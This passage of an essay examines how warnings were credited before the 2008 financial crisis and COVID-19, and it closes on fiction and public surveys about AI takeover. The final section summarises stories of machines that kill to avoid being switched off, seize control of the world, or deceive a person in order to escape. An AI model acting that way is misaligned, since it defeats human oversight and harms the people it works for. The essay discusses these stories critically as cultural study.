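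Michael Burry, a doctor who had become a hedge fund manager in California, bet on a mortgage crisis but hardly warned the public. He read the small print of bonds backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit. Many of these loans had low interest rates for only the first two years, so he expected a wave of defaults in 2007. From May 2005 he bought credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects regular premiums and pays out if a borrower or bond defaults. His investors disliked paying premiums for two years without a gain, and he had to stop many of them from withdrawing their money. From its start in 2000 to June 2008, his fund returned 489 per cent.

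### How the warners became prophets

Much of the recognition for those who had warned of the crisis came from journalists. A *New York Times Magazine* profile called Roubini "Dr. Doom" a month before Lehman failed, and *Stanford Magazine* quoted a law professor who considered Born "entirely vindicated". In 2009 Born received the John F. Kennedy Profile in Courage Award, and congressional leaders appointed her to the commission investigating the crisis. Rajan became governor of India's central bank in 2013. Shiller shared the Nobel prize in economics that year, though it was for research on asset prices in general. Another winner was Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can reliably identify a bubble.

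Burry became famous through Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short* (2010) and its 2015 film adaptation, in which Christian Bale plays him. Lewis needed characters who could lead readers through an obscure market, and a lone investor arguing with his own clients made a better story than a regulator's list of questions.

Those who had wrongly dismissed the warnings suffered little for it. Summers, who had opposed Born and criticised Rajan, became director of the White House's National Economic Council in 2009.

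People who had warned of the crisis were much easier to credit if they had a dated record than if they had only complained about house prices in conversation. In January 2009, the blog post *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* answered the claim that no one had seen the crisis coming by reproducing Rajan's paper. Born's testimony was on the public record. Burry had letters to his investors and, better still, trades, which recorded the date and the exact bonds and would have lost him money if he had been wrong.

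A correct public forecast was not enough to earn credit. Born's testimony quotes Greenspan telling Congress in July 1998 that he had "no doubt derivatives losses will mushroom" in the next serious downturn. He was right, but he is not generally considered vindicated, because he had concluded that the market needed no new rules. People seem to give credit for a warning mainly when it called for action that someone powerful refused to take.

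### Bezemer's list

Rubin said in March 2008 that "few, if any people" had anticipated the meltdown. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, set out to check claims like this. Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, knew that a stopped clock is right twice a day, and that people remember lucky forecasts much as they remember lucky novels. He therefore accepted only forecasters who met four conditions:

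1. They explained how they had reached their conclusion.
2. They predicted a recession as well as a fall in house prices, and explained the link.
3. They had made the prediction themselves, in public.
4. They gave some indication of when it would happen.

Twelve people, including Shiller, Roubini and the American economist Dean Baker, passed one of the most careful tests of who foresaw the crisis. Rajan did not, because he gave no date, although his warning is one of the most admired and Chu, in *Last laugh for the luddite*, calls his claim to have foreseen the crisis "unimpeachable". Born and Burry are not among the twelve either.

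Bezemer noticed that his twelve forecasters all paid attention to debt and to who owed what to whom, which the standard forecasting models largely ignored. He took this as evidence that they hadn't just been lucky, since people guessing at random would have little theory in common. But he had searched only among people who turned out to be right. To test the theory, he would also have needed to count forecasters who watched debt in the same way and predicted crises that never came.

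Bezemer's fourth condition was also easy to meet. The newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer qualified with a 2001 prediction that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future", although he repeated it more urgently in 2006. Stephen Keen, an Australian economist, qualified by writing in December 2006 that rising debt would push Australia into recession. When Bezemer finished his paper in June 2009, official forecasters expected the Australian economy to shrink that year. The economy grew instead, without the two consecutive quarters of contraction that usually define a recession. Keen had also bet that Australian house prices would fall by 40 per cent. He lost, and in 2010 he walked from Canberra to the country's highest mountain as the forfeit.

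Baker's forecast was more precise, so anyone can check it. In November 2006 he predicted that the US economy would shrink by 0.7 per cent in 2007 and fall into recession. The economy instead grew by 2 per cent that year, and the recession began in December, only slightly later than he had predicted.

### Predicting a crash and predicting its mechanism

A forecaster can correctly predict a crash but be wrong about how it will happen, or understand a weakness without knowing what will expose it.

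| Warner | Fall in house prices | How the financial system would fail | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born, 1998 | Not covered | Hidden, heavily indebted positions in derivatives | None |
| Rajan, 2005 | Not his main subject | Bonuses that reward hidden risks, then banks refusing to lend | None |
| Shiller, 2005–2006 | Yes | Defaults and "serious trouble in financial markets" | "Sooner than most of us expected" |
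| Roubini, 2005–2006 | Yes, by at least 30 per cent after inflation | Mortgage defaults spreading to large institutions | Within three years for house prices, 2007 for recession |
| Burry, 2005 | Yes | Default of particular mortgage bonds | 2007 |

Born described a weakness in the financial system. The figures she gave senators covered interest-rate and currency contracts, but the derivatives that ruined AIG were credit default swaps tied to mortgages, a market that barely existed in 1998. She told Stanford Magazine that the lack of oversight had made the crisis "much deeper and more pervasive", a more modest claim than having predicted it.

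Roubini changed his account of how a crisis would start. In February 2005 he and the economist Brad Setser warned that foreign lenders might stop financing America's trade deficit, and that the dollar risked a "hard landing" in 2005 or 2006. No dollar crisis came, and in the panic of 2008 the dollar rose as investors looked for safety. By the time of his IMF talk he had a much better explanation, centred on mortgages. A government that had prepared for a dollar crisis would have been poorly protected against the 2008 crisis.

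### Right once

After 2008, people wanted to know what those who had warned of the crisis expected next. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) give a reason for caution, arguing that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom predict extreme events, because such events are rare. Those who overreact to a hunch predict them often, and so are right about more of them.

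Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied forecasting accuracy using two laboratory experiments and three years of interest-rate and inflation forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst with the highest number of correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by an average of 41.5 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others. Sung Won Sohn correctly predicted unusually high inflation after visiting a maker of $250 jeans that could not keep up with demand. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

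In an invented example, two forecasters cover 40 quarters, two of which contain a crash. The bold one predicts a crash in half of the quarters, chosen at random. The careful one predicts a crash in 25 per cent of the quarters that have one and 5 per cent of those that don't.

| | Bold forecaster | Careful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of calling at least one crash | 75% | 44% |
| Expected false alarms | 19 | 1.9 |
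| Expected wrong forecasts out of 40 | 20 | 3.4 |

The bold forecaster is more likely to become famous than the careful one, even though the bold forecaster's predictions are worthless. They are as common before a quiet quarter as before a crash, so their likelihood ratio is 1. The careful forecaster warns before 25 per cent of crashes and 5 per cent of quiet quarters, which gives a ratio of 5.

The market evidence is limited. Daily Speculations objects that it covers only mid-2002 to mid-2005, calm years in which an "extreme" outcome was far milder than the 2008 crisis. The result also applies best to forecasts that give only a number. When a forecaster gives reasons, people can check them without waiting for a crash. For example, anyone could have confirmed in 1998 that hedge funds did not have to report their private derivatives.

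In October 2007, the bank analyst Meredith Whitney wrote that Citigroup was short of capital and would have to cut its dividend. Its chief executive resigned within days, and the bank cut the dividend in January 2008. In December 2010, she predicted on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that American cities and counties would have 50 to 100 sizeable defaults or more, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and said that people should start to worry within 12 months. Investors pulled billions out of municipal bond funds, but defaults in 2011 came to only a few billion dollars. Even Detroit's bankruptcy in 2013, the largest by an American city, involved about $18 billion.

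Her first forecast relied on a bank's published accounts, which she specialised in analysing. The second concerned thousands of local governments, and Bloomberg News reported in 2011 that her long written study of their finances contained no estimate of that size. Her reputation from the first forecast had carried over to the second, although she knew the subject less well and had not worked out the number on paper.

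Others who had warned of the crisis also struggled with later forecasts. In March 2009 Roubini said that the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, could fall to 600. It had just reached its lowest point of the crisis, 677, and ended the year at 1,115. In January 2023 Burry posted one word, "Sell", and two months later he admitted he had been wrong.

### Did vindication change the law?

Congress eventually regulated the derivatives market through Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which required many of the measures the CFTC had asked about.

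| | What the CFTC asked in 1998 | What Dodd-Frank required in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Should it allow clearing houses for swaps, which its rules then ruled out? | Standard swaps must go through a clearing house |
| Trading | Should it allow central trading facilities? | Most cleared swaps must trade on an exchange or similar platform |
| Dealers | Do they need to register or hold a minimum of capital? | Large dealers must do both |
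| Reporting | Do regulators need regular reports? | Firms must report all swaps to central databases |

The overlap is impressive, but Born's vindication probably mattered less than AIG's rescue, which eventually involved commitments of about $180 billion. The law also went further than her agency's 1998 document, which had even invited arguments for looser rules. The earlier dispute did give lawmakers a list of remedies that experts had already discussed, and Kingdon's theory suggests that this helps when a disaster opens the way to change. Gary Gensler, who ran the CFTC from 2009 and wrote most of the detailed rules, had supported the 2000 Act as a Treasury official before changing his mind.

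Rajan's warning about bankers' incentives led to less change. Dodd-Frank also required regulators to restrict bonuses that encourage excessive risk at banks, and gave them nine months to write the rule. They published drafts in 2011 and 2016, and several agencies tried again in 2024, but they have not issued a final rule. Lawmakers and journalists had praised his diagnosis for years by then, but their praise didn't require banks to change how they paid their staff, as the rule would have.

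The official inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, reported in January 2011. Its six Democratic appointees concluded that the crisis was avoidable, that leaders in finance and government had ignored warnings, and that the 2000 Act had been a key turning point toward the crisis. Their conclusions may well be right, but Born was one of the six, so the report does not independently confirm her warning. Hindsight also makes any disaster look more avoidable.

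The four Republican appointees dissented. Three of them, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, thought the majority had blamed the crisis on almost everything that went wrong. They listed ten causes, beginning with a worldwide glut of credit, and pointed out that European countries with different regulations had also suffered housing bubbles and bank failures. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed American housing policy, which he held responsible for most of the 27 million risky mortgages he counted.

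The European comparison casts serious doubt on the idea that Washington could have prevented the crisis by listening to Born. Capital and collateral rules for derivatives would have made it expensive for AIG to guarantee so many mortgage bonds, and reports to regulators might have revealed the danger earlier. But the rules would not have stopped lenders from making bad mortgages, or banks in Europe and America from taking on large amounts of them.

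## What did pandemic films, exercises and warnings do once COVID-19 arrived?

Warnings of a pandemic came largely from officials, whereas Born, Rajan and most of the others who warned of the financial crisis were arguing against official opinion. By the end of 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Bank, the US health department and one of the richest men in the world had all helped to spread pandemic warnings, and a Hollywood film had shown the public what a pandemic might look like.

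### What people had heard by the end of 2019

In Steven Soderbergh's *Contagion* (2011), a new virus passes from a bat to a pig and then to people. Scientists advised the film-makers, who showed contact tracing, quarantine and officials rationing a vaccine by lottery.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a major funder of vaccines, spoke at the TED conference in Vancouver in 2015, towards the end of an Ebola epidemic in West Africa. He said that if anything killed over 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus (World Economic Forum, 2020). He complained that the world had invested heavily in nuclear deterrents but very little in a system to stop epidemics.

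More warnings came in the second half of 2019. In August the US Department of Health and Human Services finished Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises in which fictional tourists caught a new bird flu in China and flew home with it. In September the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel that the WHO and the World Bank had set up a year earlier, published its first annual report, *A World at Risk* (2019). In October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Event 201, an exercise in New York about a fictional coronavirus that spread from pig farms in Brazil.

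| | Virus | Where it began | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contagion*, 2011 | Invented, from bats and pigs | East Asia | 26 million |
| Gates, 2015 | Not specified | Not specified | Over 10 million |
| Crimson Contagion, August 2019 | H7N9 influenza | China | 586,000 in the United States |
| Monitoring Board, September 2019 | As severe as the influenza of 1918 | Not specified | 50 to 80 million |
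| Event 201, October 2019 | Coronavirus, from bats and pigs | Brazil | 65 million |
| COVID-19, to May 2023 | Coronavirus | China | 7 million reported, about 28 million excess deaths |

The Monitoring Board's figures come from the National Academy of Medicine's *World at Risk from Deadly Pandemics*. The COVID-19 figures come from Cullinan (2026), *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected in normal years, so they include people who died without being tested.

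Crimson Contagion came closest to what followed in the United States. Its planners projected 586,000 American deaths, about half the number who had died of COVID-19 by May 2023, whereas the Hurricane Pam planners had projected 44 times too many. The Crimson Contagion planners were also right about why the government would struggle. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the department had no means of directing other agencies and would need more than $10 billion immediately. It also found that American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and that foreign suppliers could not make up the shortfall. In 2020 hospitals ran short of masks, and President Donald Trump signed the first emergency funding, $8.3 billion, more than six weeks after the first American case.

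HHS had little time to act on these findings. It completed the report in January 2020, the month of that first case, and restricted it to people with a need to know. The public learned of the exercise in March from a *New York Times* investigation, which Pulse Uganda also ran as *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*.

In October 2019, the first Global Health Security Index, which the Johns Hopkins center helped to produce, ranked the United States first of 195 countries for preparedness, ahead of Britain. The index also stressed that no country was fully prepared, and it gave the United States a very poor score for access to health care. On 26 February 2020, Trump held up the ranking at a press conference as evidence that the country was ready.

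### Why the warnings were easy to discount

Many people thought experts had exaggerated the last pandemic before COVID-19. In June 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, and governments bought vaccine in bulk. The illness was mild for most people, and laboratories confirmed only about 18,500 deaths worldwide. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accused drug companies of alarming governments into buying their products. In June 2010 the assembly condemned the response for wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. The same month, the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that drug manufacturers had paid some of the experts behind the WHO's advice on influenza drugs.

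The critics had some reason to complain about secrecy. The WHO had not published the names of the experts who advised it on declaring the pandemic, and shortly before the declaration it had removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths" from a description of pandemics on its website. But in 2011 an outside review led by the American doctor Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions. It also concluded that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic".

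In 2012 researchers estimated that the 2009 pandemic had killed about 284,000 people in its first year, some 15 times the number of confirmed deaths. Influenza kills at least that many people in many ordinary years, though the victims in 2009 were much younger than usual. People who remembered a false alarm were therefore partly right about the scale, but a pandemic did occur, as warned.

The dispute probably had practical effects. The French press mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, because the country had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine in 2009 and used only a small part of them. Over the next decade the state let its reserve of surgical masks shrink from about a billion to roughly 150 million. Officials had other reasons, including a decision to make employers responsible for some of the supply, but after 2009 few politicians wanted to defend a large stockpile. In March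 2020 Wodarg accused experts of exaggerating again, this time about COVID-19, in a video that spread widely in Germany.

Other recent outbreaks gave Europeans and Americans similar reasons for calm. SARS killed fewer than 800 people in 2003 before health workers stopped it, and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 hardly spread beyond West Africa. But in South Korea, an outbreak of MERS, also caused by a coronavirus, killed 38 people in 2015. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and tests were in wide use within weeks of the country's first COVID-19 case. This small outbreak at home seems to have prepared South Korea better than years of global warnings prepared richer countries.

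### Watching *Contagion* during a pandemic

Unlike *The China Syndrome*, which was new when the accident at Three Mile Island happened, *Contagion* was nine years old in 2020, and the outbreak led people to seek it out. It was the 270th most popular older title at Warner Bros. at the end of December 2019 and rose to second early in 2020, behind the Harry Potter films, according to ABS-CBN's *'Contagion,' Steven Soderbergh's 2011 thriller, is climbing up the charts*. Fortune (2020) reported that visits to piracy sites in search of the film were up 5,609 per cent on a year earlier, from a low base of 546 to a little over 30,000.

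People who watched *Contagion* in March 2020 already knew about the virus, so a survey of them could not show that the film had made them worry. Some may have watched it because they wanted to know what would happen next. Several of the actors took advantage of the interest in the film by recording public health messages with scientists at Columbia University.

Frightening films may also help people cope. Coltan Scrivner and three colleagues surveyed 310 people online early in the pandemic for a study published in 2021. Fans of horror films reported less psychological distress than other people. Fans of "prepper" films, about zombies, alien invasions or the end of the world, reported being more resilient and better prepared. The researchers suggested that such films let viewers practise handling fear.

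The best-known result therefore concerns horror fans in general and has little to do with *Contagion* itself. It is also only a correlation, and people who enjoy horror may have been calmer to begin with. Everyone in the study rated their own resilience. *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, a later paper on horror and the brain, says that people who had seen more horror films reported "increased" resilience, but a single survey cannot show an increase.

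### The film and Britain's vaccine order

The clearest claim that *Contagion* affected policy comes from Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary. *Matt Hancock tells LBC how film Contagion alerted him* (Grafton-Green, 2021) reports that he credited the film with inspiring him to order enough vaccine quickly and to settle early who would get it first, though he added that he "wouldn't say that film is my primary source of advice". VICE's *UK Health Secretary Says 'Contagion' Helped Convince Him to Buy 100m Vaccine* reports that he overruled officials who had recommended 30 million doses, ordering 100 million instead. At two doses each, the smaller order would have covered 15 million people and the larger one 50 million, in a country of about 67 million.

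Hancock told this story in February 2021, when the vaccine programme was going well but much else in Britain's response had not gone well. Bush (2021), in *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, thought that praising the film let Hancock avoid drawing attention to failures outside his department. But a former adviser told Sky News that Hancock "would keep referring to the end of the film", which suggests he didn't make up the film's influence afterwards.

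Richard Clarke credited Tom Clancy's novels with making him think about aircraft as weapons. Like Clarke, Hancock was an official who already had reason to think about the problem. The film seems to have drawn his attention to one part of it, the scramble for the first doses. He could have reached the same decision from the size of Britain's population, but nobody can say whether he would have.

### How an exercise became a plot

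The organisers of Event 201 planned and held the exercise openly. Two months in advance, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2019) announced the date, the place and its partners, the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Anyone could watch the exercise online on 18 October 2019. On 17 January 2020, when the new virus was already spreading in China, the partners issued seven recommendations for governments and businesses.

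Journalists then reported the scenario as a forecast. The *Daily Mail* said health experts had "predicted" that the virus would kill 65 million people, and later corrected the story, according to Snopes' *Did Health Experts 'Predict' New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied on 24 January, in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), that the exercise was not a prediction and that its invented virus was not similar to the real one. By then many people had read that experts had predicted the outbreak in detail three months before it happened, and some asked how the experts could have known.

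Gates was an obvious suspect because his foundation had helped to run the exercise and spent heavily on vaccines, which seemed to give him both the means and a motive. *COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Discussion on Twitter* lists things that people may have taken as evidence against him, including pandemic simulations, a digital identity programme, a patent with three sixes in its number and the 2015 talk. In the talk he had urged governments to prepare, but someone who already suspected him could hear it as a statement of intent.

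In May 2020 the video *Plandemic* claimed that global elites had planned the outbreak for profit. A sequel that August prominently featured Event 201. *Most Americans have heard of the conspiracy theory* (Mitchell, Jurkowitz and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of Americans conducted in June, between the two videos.

| | Had heard that powerful people planned the outbreak | Thought it probably or definitely true |
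|---|---|---|
| All adults | 71% | 25% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 72% | 34% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 70% | About 18% |

Pew Research Center's *A look at the Americans who believe there is some truth* (2020) reports that 5 per cent of adults thought the theory was definitely true and another 20 per cent thought it was probably true. Only 10 per cent had watched any of *Plandemic*, so even if the video had convinced every viewer, at least 15 per cent of adults must have picked up the idea elsewhere. Among people who had heard the theory, 56 per cent of those who relied mainly on Trump and his task force for news about the virus thought it was probably or definitely true, compared with 22 per cent of those who relied mainly on national news outlets.

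Pew did not ask about Event 201, so the survey cannot show how many people believed in a plot because of the exercise. Some would surely have believed in one without it. *"Thought I'd Share First" and Other Conspiracy Theory Tweets* notes that people blamed the influenza of 1889 on electric light, and quotes the political scientist Joseph Uscinski's remark that conspiracy theories are often "about accusing powerful people of doing terrible things". People who were already inclined to suspect someone could point to Event 201's date, guest list and hours of video.

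### Why details arouse suspicion

A vague warning, such as that a pandemic will come one day, gives a suspicious reader nothing to compare with the facts. Event 201, by contrast, involved a coronavirus and took place about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases. Coincidence seems too weak to explain each match. People tend to leave out the mismatches when they retell the story, as they did with the *Titan* and the *Titanic*. The imagined outbreak began on pig farms in Brazil and killed 65 million people.

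But coincidences of this kind are not very unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that organisations around the world hold ten pandemic exercises a year. One in five uses a coronavirus, a natural choice after SARS and MERS, and each has a 1 in 4 chance of falling in the last three months before a real outbreak. The chance that a given exercise does both is 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is

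1 − (19/20)^10 = 40 per cent

Global Health NOW's *Clade X* (2018) describes an earlier exercise that the Johns Hopkins center ran in May 2018, in which a different virus killed many people, including American troops in Jordan. If a similar outbreak had followed, people would have studied Clade X for clues and ignored Event 201. Planners rehearse for pandemics for the same reasons that pandemics eventually happen, and Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* calls the timing neither coincidence nor conspiracy.

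The exercise is evidence of a plot only if it was more likely to happen with a plot than without one. People who meant to release a virus would have good reason not to rehearse on camera with journalists watching. A public exercise is therefore at least as likely without a plot as with one, so it should not make anyone more suspicious. Committed believers answer that elites enjoy announcing their plans. They could even count fact checks as part of the scheme, because one of the exercise's seven recommendations was to do more against misinformation.

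The suspicion can also fall on entertainers, who have no power to carry out what they describe. In March 2001 the Fox network broadcast the first episode of *The Lone Gunmen*, in which conspirators inside the US government take remote control of an airliner and aim it at the World Trade Center, hoping that a new war will revive arms sales. The heroes divert the plane. After the attacks that September, people who blamed the government cited the episode as a leak or a hidden announcement. It was especially useful to them because the plot had the same target and also blamed people in the government.

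Crimson Contagion seems to have attracted much less suspicion than Event 201, although its details would seem to invite more. The US government ran it, kept the results confidential, and had the virus start in China. In the scenario, the WHO had declared a pandemic by the 47th day after the first American case; in 2020 it first used the word on the 51st day. Crimson Contagion may have attracted less suspicion because newspapers introduced it as a warning that the Trump administration had ignored, whereas they introduced Event 201 as an uncanny prediction. Crimson Contagion also had no famous billionaire attached to it and involved influenza, which made the match with COVID-19 less striking.

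*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* observes that the same people frequently believed both that the virus was a hoax and that someone had engineered it. These beliefs contradict each other, but both imply that the authorities are lying. People have kept making the second claim since the pandemic. *Misinformation in Social Media Narratives on Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* reports that 362 of 544 Facebook and Instagram posts claimed that someone had engineered the H5N1 bird flu outbreaks, often with the hashtag "#plandemic". The posts are not a sample of public opinion, but they show that people now have an explanation ready for the next outbreak.

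### Preparedness since the pandemic

Earlier warnings helped in some ways. In 2017 the Gates Foundation and several governments launched a fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases. It supported an Oxford University vaccine against MERS, and the team adapted the same technology for COVID-19 in 2020.

In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. It cannot take effect until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Poorer countries don't want to hand over samples and genetic data and then wait for vaccines, as many did during COVID-19. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African countries want to always keep pathogen samples and data in national or regional hands, and to give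 manufacturers access only if they sign a contract to share the benefits. Some negotiators doubt how much that would achieve, since companies may be able to get the genetic sequences anyway. The annex was due in May 2026, but the target is now May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

The United Nations adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness in October 2026 by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. Cullinan (2026), in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, quotes campaigners who welcomed it but found "few concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments". According to the declaration, preparedness funding falls short by $15 billion a year. The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, awarded $499.6 million in February 2026 (Fletcher, 2026, *The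 Crisis That Didn't Happen*), which is about 3 per cent of that annual shortfall.

The Monitoring Board, which had warned of a pandemic three months before COVID-19 appeared, thinks the world is no safer. Its *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) reports that development aid is falling to levels last seen in 2009. Vaccines against mpox, a viral disease that has caused two international emergencies since 2022, took almost two years to reach the poorer countries affected, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. The Board closes at the end of 2026. Some advocates have changed their argument in response to the lack of money. *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that officials and drug company executives now want governments to treat preparedness as national security instead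 of optional health spending.

COVID-19 was by far the deadliest event discussed here, and it was preceded by the most official warnings. Governments began negotiating a treaty in response, but in 2026 they were still arguing over who would pay and who would benefit. Katrina led Congress to rebuild levees around a single region, whereas pandemic preparedness requires nearly 200 governments to keep spending on something their voters will never see if it works.

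### Why the experts did not keep their authority

Many of the people who had warned of a pandemic had to help manage one. Anthony Fauci, who led the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, predicted in January 2017 that the new Trump administration would face a "surprise outbreak". Three years later he became the best-known adviser on the COVID-19 response, and Americans judged him on masks, closed schools and vaccine mandates. Nobody blamed Burry and Roubini for the bailouts after they predicted the 2008 financial crisis, because they had no responsibility for managing it.

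How long schools should stay closed depends on how much harm the virus does to children and their families, how much harm the closures do, and how to weigh one against the other. Foreseeing a pandemic does not settle these questions. Experts could inform the decision but had no special authority on how to weigh the harms. They sometimes disagreed, and their advice changed as they learned more. US officials told the public not to buy masks in February 2020 and recommended cloth ones in April. Such changes can be reasonable, but they look like error or deceit to people who already distrust those giving the advice.

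The experts' idea of preparedness was also incomplete. Cullinan reports that the PRIME Commission, an international research group, studied 20 countries and found that governments had relied on technical plans that did little for people in crowded housing or insecure jobs, who could not isolate or afford to stop working. Countries with universal health care, social protection and trusted institutions did better, among them New Zealand, South Korea and Finland. The experts who ranked the United States first had counted many of its strengths, such as laboratories, but these were not enough.

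In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in October 2023. Among Republicans it fell from 85 to 61 per cent. Most Americans still trusted scientists, but the two parties had moved far apart, and experts trusted by only one party have much less influence when the other is in power.

Someone who shared this suspicion later joined the US government. In 2021 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer and prominent critic of vaccines, published a bestselling book attacking Fauci and Gates. One chapter presents pandemic exercises, including Event 201, as rehearsals for authoritarian control. In February 2025 Kennedy became the head of HHS, the department that had run Crimson Contagion. That August HHS cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, on the grounds that such vaccines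 do not protect well against respiratory infections. Two of the first COVID-19 vaccines used mRNA, and many scientists regard it as the fastest way to make a vaccine against the next pandemic.

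## What had fiction and experts told people about AI before July 2026?

Unlike pandemics, an AI takeover has never happened, so before July 2026 people could get their idea of one only from stories or experts' arguments. The stories were older and much better known, and most described a different danger from the one that worried the experts.

### From *R.U.R.* to *Ex Machina*

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that opened in January 1921. Many later stories have reused its plot, in which artificial workers rise up against the people who made them.

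| Work | Machine | Why it becomes dangerous | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.*, 1920 | Artificial workers | They resent serving humans | They kill almost everyone |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey*, 1968 | HAL, a spaceship's computer | It decides that the crew's plan to switch it off threatens the mission | It kills most of the crew before the survivor disconnects it |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, 1970 | A computer in charge of American nuclear missiles | Its task is to prevent war, and it takes control of the world to do so | It wins |
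| *WarGames*, 1983 | A military computer that simulates wars | It can't tell a game from a real war | It learns that nobody can win, and stops |
| *The Terminator*, 1984 | Skynet, a defence network with an army of robots | It becomes self-aware and sees all humans as a threat | It starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors |
| *Ex Machina*, 2014 | Ava, a robot in the form of a woman | She wants to escape from her maker | She tricks a man into helping her and leaves him locked in |

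HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, impressed the public "where scientists had not", according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. But I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had already warned about superhuman machines, advised the film's director, Stanley Kubrick. James Bridges, who wrote the screenplay for *Colossus*, later directed *The China Syndrome*.

*WarGames* probably had the most direct effect on policy. President Reagan saw it in June 1983 and asked his top general whether someone could really break into military computers like the teenager in the film. The general reported that the problem was much worse than that, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers. He acted on the film's hacking story but not on its story about a machine that tries to start a war. The hacking idea had come from Willis Ware, a computer security specialist at the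 RAND Corporation, who told the screenwriters that even a secure military computer might be reachable from outside.

Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* describes the stock plot as one in which a master race of intelligent robots sets out to destroy humanity. *The Terminator* fits this best. *Colossus* and *WarGames* don't fit it well, since their computers have no bodies, hate no one and just pursue the task their makers gave them.

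The robot version became the standard one for practical reasons. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which draws on workshops with more than 150 experts, points out that film needs bodies on the screen, that conflict makes a better story than harmony, and that studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. Newspapers then borrowed images from the films, and in Britain the Terminator was the usual illustration for articles about AI safety.

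### What the public had picked up

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study ideas about AI at the University of Cambridge, examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their humanity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will no longer need one another. And they hope AI will give them power over others but fear it will rise up against them, as Colossus and Skynet do after starting out as weapons meant to keep their owners safe. Whether a story is hopeful or frightening depends largely on who is in control.

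For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked a sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about these eight ideas. Among the 622 who described AI in their own words, 42 per cent mentioned computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. The uprising was the third best-known idea, and 44 per cent had heard of it. Thirty per cent thought it likely to come true and 16 per cent thought it unlikely. More people were concerned about AI replacing humans in jobs and relationships (51 per cent) than about an uprising (45 per cent).

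This is weaker evidence for the influence of films than it looks. In the survey, the uprising scenario was worded as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which fits the experts' warnings as well as it fits *The Terminator*. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of them named that film. People in lower-income groups were less likely to have heard of the scenario (39 per cent, compared with 47 per cent of better-off people). This surprised Cave and colleagues, because tabloids use Terminator pictures so often.

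Officials have also drawn on fiction. Dihal said in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that a 100-page US Navy report had cited Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules meant to stop the robots in his stories from harming people. She found this "slightly terrifying" because Asimov invented the laws as a storytelling device.

### What researchers were afraid of

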